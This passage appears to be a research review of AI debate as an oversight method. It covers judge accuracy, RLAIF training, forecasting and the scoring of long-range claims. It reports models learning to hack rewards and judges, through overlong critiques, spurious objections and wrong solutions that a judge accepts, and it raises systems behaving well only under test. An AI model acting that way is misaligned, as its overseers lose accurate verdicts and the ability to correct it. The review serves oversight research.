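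When the researchers described a judge who would disagree with a debating model's own view, the model often chose to defend the judge's side. The judge also favoured whichever side spoke second when the two sides spoke in turn.

### Using debate verdicts as a reward

Irving, Christiano and Amodei intended debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. In training, a judge's verdict on one debate matters less than what a model learns from thousands of verdicts. If the judge keeps making the same mistake, the model can learn to exploit it and win rewards without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking.

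Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate would help a weak AI judge produce better verdicts to use as rewards. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and the judge decided whether it was correct. For comparison, the stronger model defended its solution without a critic, which is a fairer baseline than forcing a consultant to argue for a wrong answer. The researchers scored judges on how well they recognised both correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

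Debate improved the scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It mostly helped by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once there was a critic. Without a critic, one judge, gpt-oss-20B, had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it had done so in only 16–31%, and it tended to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it.

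Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Adding rebuttals changed few verdicts, so for a single decision a short critique may do as well as a full debate. Five pairings are too few to be sure that the same two conditions will predict success elsewhere.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as its reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer.

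| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The improvement of about two points closes 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

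This success depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early trials without a limit, the critic came to write much longer replies and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge by default unless designers restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the model's accuracy improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

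### Letting the advisers change their minds

If debaters learn to exploit judges because they have to win, removing that goal might help. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two strong models look for the exact point on which they disagreed. After each round, a model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The researchers took questions from three very hard tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, and used only the 620 on which the models initially disagreed and one was right. The table shows average accuracy.

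| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading two independent explanations | 57.0% |
| Judge after the advisers try to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
| The stronger adviser alone | 64.6% |

After advisers debated a right answer against a wrong one, these judges picked the right one about as often as a coin toss would have. They did better when the advisers explained their answers without seeing each other's. Resolving the disagreement helped more, but the judges still did slightly worse than if they had trusted the stronger adviser from the start.

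The judge also had little influence on that result, because the advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases and the judge then almost always accepted their answer, even when it was wrong. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are basically honest, which is doubtful in the situations where supervision matters most. For stronger judges the order reversed and debate led by about three or four points, perhaps because those judges could follow the dispute and learn from it.

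### Questions about the future

No known study has had a human or AI judge decide debates about future events and later scored the verdicts against what happened. In the closest experiments, several AI models exchanged forecasts and reasons, then revised their own forecasts. The models had no opposing sides to defend and no separate judge.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, used 250 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 231 from a test called FutureX. In the setup they call standard debate, three copies of a model read the same documents and discussed them. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

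| Method | Polymarket questions | FutureX questions |
|---|---|---|
| One model reasoning step by step | 0.206 | 0.261 |
| Three copies debating the same documents | 0.182 | 0.243 |
| Same probability every time, equal to the share that resolved "yes" | 0.178 | 0.229 |
| Three copies discussing partly different documents | 0.165 | 0.221 |

Debate among copies of a model produced better forecasts than a single model, but worse ones than giving every question the same probability. Forecasters could not have known that probability in advance, so this is a demanding comparison. The copies mostly imitated each other, and their disagreement shrank by about three quarters after one round. When each copy had some documents that the others had not read, it had a reason to keep its forecast and new information to share.

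The copies also did better on Polymarket questions when they exchanged only reasons and documents, without seeing one another's probabilities. Their score fell to 0.165 even when all three had read the same material. Hiding the probabilities made almost no difference on FutureX.

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested AI forecasts on 202 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and scored them by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so lower is better. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read one another's forecasts and reasons, the loss fell from 0.501 to 0.481, or about 4% (*p* = .017). Forecasts did not improve when three copies of the same model did this. The researchers tested four set-ups without correcting for the number of tests, and a simple correction would raise the *p*-value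 to about .07.

### What the judges could check

The experiments differ in how much a judge could verify without trusting either side.

| What the judge could check | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotations from a hidden text | Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues | Large gains |
| The whole problem and the proposed solution | Elasky and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues | Gains if the judge checks the critic's points, or if the critic has a word limit |
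| Cited scientific sources | Rahman and colleagues | Gain of about 7 points |
| Little beyond the arguments | Carro and colleagues (2026); Jiang and colleagues | Gain for people, mixed results for AI judges |
| Nothing, as there was no answer key | Carro and colleagues (2025) | Accuracy unknown |
| Documents about events still to come | Li and colleagues; Schneider and Schramm | No judge, small gains at best for copies or mixed groups debating the same material |

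Judges generally did best when they had something concrete to check, but there were exceptions. Human judges in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues improved even though they could verify almost nothing, and gpt-oss-20B stopped checking even though it could see the whole problem. The sizes of the gains can't be compared across studies because the tasks, judges and comparisons differ too much.

In all the experiments that scored judges for accuracy, the answer already existed in a text, in the scientific literature or in the logic of the problem, and a debater on the right side could often point to it. In a debate about what will happen in 2040, neither side can point to the answer. The judge can still check quotations, past records and arithmetic, but no experiment has measured how much these checks help a judge choose the right forecast.

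## Using human-judged AI debate for claims that will not resolve for years

Suppose a company wants to know whether a training method will keep its AI systems honest until the end of 2036. Two AI systems could debate the question in front of a human judge, but the judge would lack most of what helped judges in the experiments. No document contains the answer for the debaters to quote, and the company has no answer key to check the judge's decision against. Even after a hundred such debates, the judge would have no track record on these claims, because none of the claims would have resolved.

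Training the debaters makes the problem worse because they can learn to exploit the judge's systematic errors, which Carro and colleagues call judge hacking. They cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues, who show that such errors could let a dishonest debater win and suggest that a varied jury might reduce the risk. Kenton and colleagues detected this kind of failure in their mathematics experiments because they had an answer key. The company would have no answer key for a claim about 2036, so it would see only that the judge was becoming more convinced.

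### What a verdict is worth

Suppose a judge picks the right side 60% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. The judge then upholds 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones, so a favourable verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the company gave the training method a 10% chance of working before the debate, a favourable verdict raises the odds from 1:9 to 1.5:9, which is a probability of about 14%.

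Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 claims like this one, 10 are true and 90 are false. The judge upholds 6 of the true ones and 36 of the false ones, so only 6 of the 42 favourable verdicts are correct.

| Judge's accuracy on either side | Probability after a verdict for the claim | Probability after a verdict against it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 14% | 7% |
| 80% | 31% | 3% |
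| 90% | 50% | 1% |
| 99% | 92% | 0.1% |

People in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues were right 57.6% of the time after a debate. At that accuracy, a verdict that a claim is true would raise a 10% prior to about 13%. The weighted vote of several people was right 65.3% of the time, enough to raise it to 17%. Those questions concerned facts that somebody already knew, and accuracy would probably be lower on a claim about the next decade.

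The judge's accuracy could even be below 50% if the debaters had learned to exploit the judge. With a judge who is right 40% of the time, a favourable verdict should lower the company's estimate from 10% to 7%. If the company believed the same judge was right 80% of the time, it would raise its estimate to 31% instead. A verdict is therefore little use without a trustworthy figure for the judge's accuracy, which is hard to get when none of the claims have resolved.

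### Experts as the answer key

Expert opinion can substitute for an answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used it to test whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals, whose value may not be clear for years. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

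At first the researchers hardly agreed. When one of them preferred one proposal to another, researchers outside the pair shared that preference 53% of the time. After the discussions, the figure was 49% for all preferences and 68% for those held with strong confidence. Discussion alone evidently did not bring the experts to a common view, so Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion, with strong confidence in both scores. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of the resulting 92 preferences.

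The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the 92 preferences, and every other model's agreement was within the range of chance. Fable 5 agreed with 69% of the 74 preferences between proposals written for different questions, which implies that it agreed with only about a quarter of the 18 between proposals for the same question. When two proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it, although their instructions told them not to.

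Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance in this study, where the lowest score was about 41%. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so a score below 50% may be bad luck. If it isn't, a user would do better by reversing the model's choices, but couldn't know that without the experts' answers.

These figures all measure agreement with experts, not whether the research succeeded. Suppose experts prefer the better proposal 65% of the time, and a model agrees with them equally often whether they are right or wrong. A model that agreed with 77% of their preferences would then pick the better proposal 58% of the time (0.77 × 0.65 + 0.23 × 0.35). A model that agreed with 60% would pick it 53% of the time, and a judge with that accuracy would raise a 10% prior only to 11%.

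A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which the study's timetable confirms. The commenter also noted that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web, and doubted that either the researchers or Fable 5 had enough to form a considered opinion. Giving the researchers more time might increase their agreement with one another, but it would not show whether they were right.

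Other tests measure research judgement by outcomes. The earlier *TastyBench* asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but the researchers suspect that citations are a poor measure of value. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on a fixed problem, and a separate coding agent ran them. Across eight tasks, the best model, Opus 5.5, used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

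Models can beat experts on one test and score near chance on another because designing the next experiment is a different skill from choosing which project deserves months of work. *TASTE* also tests agreement with people who often disagree among themselves. But the models did well on the test in which results came back within days, and a company judging a ten-year claim won't get results that quickly.

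### Testing judges on old questions

Researchers could also hold debates on questions that events have already settled. The debaters would have to be models whose training data ended before the outcome, since otherwise they could report it. The judge must not know the outcome either, so researchers using human judges would have to choose obscure questions.

*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) could provide a good set of debate questions. Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For example, Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist, but recent models rarely invent citations. Twenty-two findings had expired, meaning no more than a fifth of the original effect remained. Another 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3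 had grown stronger. Two older models could debate whether a given finding would last, and researchers could score the judge's verdict immediately because the outcome is already known.

The judge would have to beat the simple rule of always answering "it will fade," which would be right about 39 of the 50 findings, or 78%. A judge who was right 75% of the time would therefore have gained nothing from the debates. With only 50 questions, a measured accuracy of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so the judge's true accuracy could be no better than chance or nearly 75%.

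The same results are a reason to start with a low probability that a training method will work for ten years. The comparison is imperfect because most of the expired findings were failures that newer models no longer make, and a good training method might outlast a weakness. Findings about models' preferences and judgements lasted better. One of the three that grew stronger was the tendency of AI judges to favour their own work, which is a problem for replacing the human judge with an AI.

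Researchers also need to check that the debaters' training data didn't include the answers. In a discussion of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, one reader describes giving a model only a paper's title and authors and asking it to recall as many details as possible. A model whose training ended before the paper appeared can provide a baseline for how much can be guessed from the title. This test would catch a model that has memorized the paper, but not one that has learned the outcome from later writing on the same subject.

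The short forecast horizon is harder to fix. In late 2026, researchers can test a model whose training data end in late 2024 on only two years of later events. To test a ten-year horizon, they would need a model trained entirely on text from before the end of 2016. They could build one, but it would have much less text to learn from and would know nothing about systems like ChatGPT. It would probably also argue less well than the systems the company wants to supervise. A strong debater may easily mislead a judge whom a weak one could not, so the measured accuracy could be far too high.

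### Splitting a claim into dated parts

A long-range claim may imply predictions that can be checked sooner. For example, if the training method works, models trained with it should admit to breaking a rule in at least 95% of cases where the testers know they broke one, in a test at the end of 2028. After a debate, the judge could decide whether this prediction is likely to be correct, and the company could score that decision two years later.

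The strength of the evidence from such a part depends on its likelihood ratio. Suppose a method has a 10% chance of lasting until 2036. If it will last, it has a 95% chance of passing a test in 2028, and if it will fail before 2036, it has an 80% chance of passing. A pass raises the probability that the method will last to only 12%, because most methods that fail later would also pass. A failure lowers it to under 3%, as would a verdict against the method from a judge who is right 80% of the time. If the danger is that very capable systems will recognise tests and behave well only during them, a pass in 2028 may provide no evidence that the method will last.

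Forecasters have had trouble finding short-range questions that help settle long-range disagreements. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk expected even their best short-range question to narrow their disagreement only slightly. In AI debate, the systems would also have an incentive to choose uninformative questions, because each could list predictions that are likely to come true whichever side is right and then cite them as support for its own side.

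A judge could guard against this by requiring both systems to estimate how probable each part is if the whole claim is true, and how probable it is if the claim is false. The judge can ignore any part for which the two numbers are nearly equal. The systems may still disagree about those numbers, and no event in 2028 will settle that disagreement.

Small differences in probability also compound when a claim is true only if all of its parts are. A method with a 95% chance of surviving each of five two-year periods has a 77% chance of lasting the decade. At 90% for each period, the chance is 59%. A judge would have to tell 95% from 90% for each of the five periods, which is a milder version of the problem that obfuscated arguments cause.

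### Probabilities instead of winners

A judge who thinks the method has a 10% chance of working before the debate and a 14% chance afterwards would vote against it both times. Asking the judge for a probability would capture the change, and developers could then reward debaters for changing the judge's estimate rather than for winning the vote.

Probabilities can also be checked for consistency before the outcome is known. A judge who gives the method a 20% chance of lasting ten years should give it at least a 20% chance of lasting five, and the judge's answer should not depend on which debater speaks first. In a similar check by Baig and colleagues, swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models with larger changes also tended to agree less with the experts, so inconsistency can be a sign of a poor judge.

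A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. Someone who gives every training method a 90% chance of lasting five years and an 85% chance of lasting ten will pass these checks even if all the methods fail within a year.

The advisers' own probabilities could help too. Suppose an AI adviser always backs whichever of two answers it considers more likely. When it is wrong, it gave the right answer a probability of at most one half, so the squared gap between that probability and 1 is at least a quarter. The Brier score is the average of these squared gaps over all questions, and Jiang and colleagues use this to prove that the adviser's error rate cannot exceed four times its Brier score. An adviser with a Brier score of 0.10 is wrong at most 40% of the time, while a score of 0.25 sets no limit. They also prove that a weak judge does better when the advisers try to resolve their disagreement than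 when they debate, if both advisers are reasonably well calibrated. Nobody has measured whether any adviser is that well calibrated on ten-year claims about AI.

### Waiting for the outcome, or betting on it

The company could record every judge's probability now and pay out according to the Brier score at the end of 2036, much as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament delayed some of its rewards. This gives judges a reason to be honest, but a weak one, because $100 paid in ten years is worth only about $68 today at an interest rate of 4%. The delayed payouts can't be used to train the debaters, because developers need a reward for them within hours.

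A betting market would produce a price immediately, but traders would have little reason to correct small errors in it. Suppose a contract costs 10 cents and pays $1 at the end of 2036 if the method has worked. If a judge with 60% accuracy decides that it will work, a trader who started with a 10% prior should raise it to about 14%. The expected return on the contract is then 40%, but over ten years this is only 3.4% a year, less than a safe bond paying 4%. The trader would have to believe the chance was about 15% before the contract was worth buying.

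Sceptics have even less reason to trade. Someone who is certain the method will fail must stake 90 cents to receive $1 in 2036, a return of about 1.1% a year. The price of an unlikely claim can therefore stay too high for years. Paying interest on traders' stakes would remove most of this distortion.

Paying interest cannot help if the outcome stays hidden. A system that successfully deceives people until 2036 looks honest, so the contract might pay the wrong side. If the method fails badly enough to cause a catastrophe, the winners may not be able to collect.

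Delayed scoring still has one good use: researchers could measure how judges' accuracy falls as claims take longer to resolve, as Tetlock did with his forecasters. Judges would record probabilities now for claims that resolve after one, two, five and ten years. By 2028 researchers would have results for the one-year and two-year claims, and they would have to use those to guess the judges' accuracy on the longer ones.

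### Scoring against what people will think

Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait for claims to resolve, and it worked well on questions that resolved within weeks. For AI debate, the company could form two panels of judges, keep them apart, and pay each judge to match the other panel's median.

If both panels read the same debate, a misleading argument could fool both, and the company would reward them for agreeing. Holding a separate debate for each panel, with different AI systems, would reduce that risk. Copies of one AI model would make poor panels because they could agree just because they share a bias. With human panels, the problem is too little agreement. The researchers in *TASTE* agreed about half the time before they talked, so individuals paid to match one another would have struggled to predict each other's judgments. The medians of larger panels should be steadier than individual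 judgments.

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a different method in *AI safety via market making*. One model predicts what a person will think of a claim at the end of the procedure. A second model, the adversary, is trained to write something that moves the person as far as possible from that prediction. Suppose the first model predicts that the person will give the training method a 40% chance. The adversary writes that nobody has tried the method on systems able to recognise tests, and the person drops to 15%. The first model learns to predict 15% from the start, unless the adversary also has an argument that would push the person back up. Training should settle on a prediction that no further argument can shift, as a market price settles once traders have accounted for the news.

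Human-judged debate doesn't require knowing the outcome, which makes it attractive for claims about 2036. A trick that stops working once exposed should have no lasting effect, because the opposing debater gains by exposing it in the next round. But the judge may still be wrong even when no further argument would change their mind.

Training may also never settle. Suppose the claim is about how many of 1,000 tossed coins came up heads, and the person can look at only one coin at a time. Each coin the adversary reveals shifts the person's estimate slightly, so the adversary always has more to show. The person's task is also harder than a debate judge's, because they have to work out the right answer from the arguments shown rather than recognise the better of two arguments.

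There is little evidence on how well the method works. In a 2024 course project, *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes showed that openly available language models can play the roles, but had not yet implemented the training and did not test whether the answers improve. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) adapts the idea to several language models that act as traders and update a shared probability as they add evidence. That probability is meant to settle on the traders' collective belief, so it will be wrong if they share a mistake.

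### Which claims break into checkable steps

Defenders of AI debate can reply that these objections overstate the judge's task, which is only to settle the small question that the debaters arrive at. Someone who has no idea whether a training method will last ten years can still see that the experiment cited for it tested only small models. They can add that the judge's verdict should be compared with the same person's unaided judgement. Companies will decide whether to rely on training methods in any case, and a judge who is right 60% of the time is better than one who is guessing.

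It is fair to compare debate with unaided judgement, and people became more accurate after a debate in the studies by Rahman and by Carro. But nobody has made that comparison for long-range claims, and debate can make judges worse, as it did with small AI models. A debate that left accuracy unchanged could still do harm if the company trusted a formal verdict more than it would have trusted one employee's hunch.

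How far the debaters can narrow a question depends on the claim. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and classified the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. A debater could clear up most of these by pointing to a page. That would not settle the 23% that came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave, or the 21% in which the researchers weighed importance, novelty and ease differently.

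Long-range claims vary in the same way.

| Claim | What a judge can check now | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A country will have more people over 65 in 2040 than today | How many people are now over 51, and current death rates | Migration and changes in death rates |
| A training method rewards honesty, given certain assumptions | Each step of the proof | Nothing, though future systems may not meet the assumptions |
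| A training method will fail within ten years | Whether it already fails in a current model | Later failures, if it works today |
| A training method will keep systems honest for ten years | Results so far | The behaviour of systems that nobody has built |
| The 21st century will belong to China | Current output, trade and population | Nearly everything |

Debaters can divide the population claim into parts that are easy to check, because most of the people concerned are already alive and the rest is arithmetic. The claim about honesty depends mainly on whether results from today's systems will carry over to much more capable ones, and debaters cannot divide that question into easier ones.

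The third claim is the opposite of the fourth but easier to establish, because one clear failure today would prove it. Debate may therefore be more useful for rejecting training methods than for approving them. Suppose a judge upholds 95% of the methods that will last but rejects only 35% of those that won't, because the rest have no flaw that a debater can demonstrate yet. If the prior probability that a method will last is 10%, approval raises it to 14%, while rejection lowers it to under 2%.

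Those figures assume that the judge rarely rejects a sound method. The critic in Wells's experiment learned to raise spurious objections. If such objections also led the judge to reject 30% of the sound methods, a rejection would lower the estimate only from 10% to about 9%.
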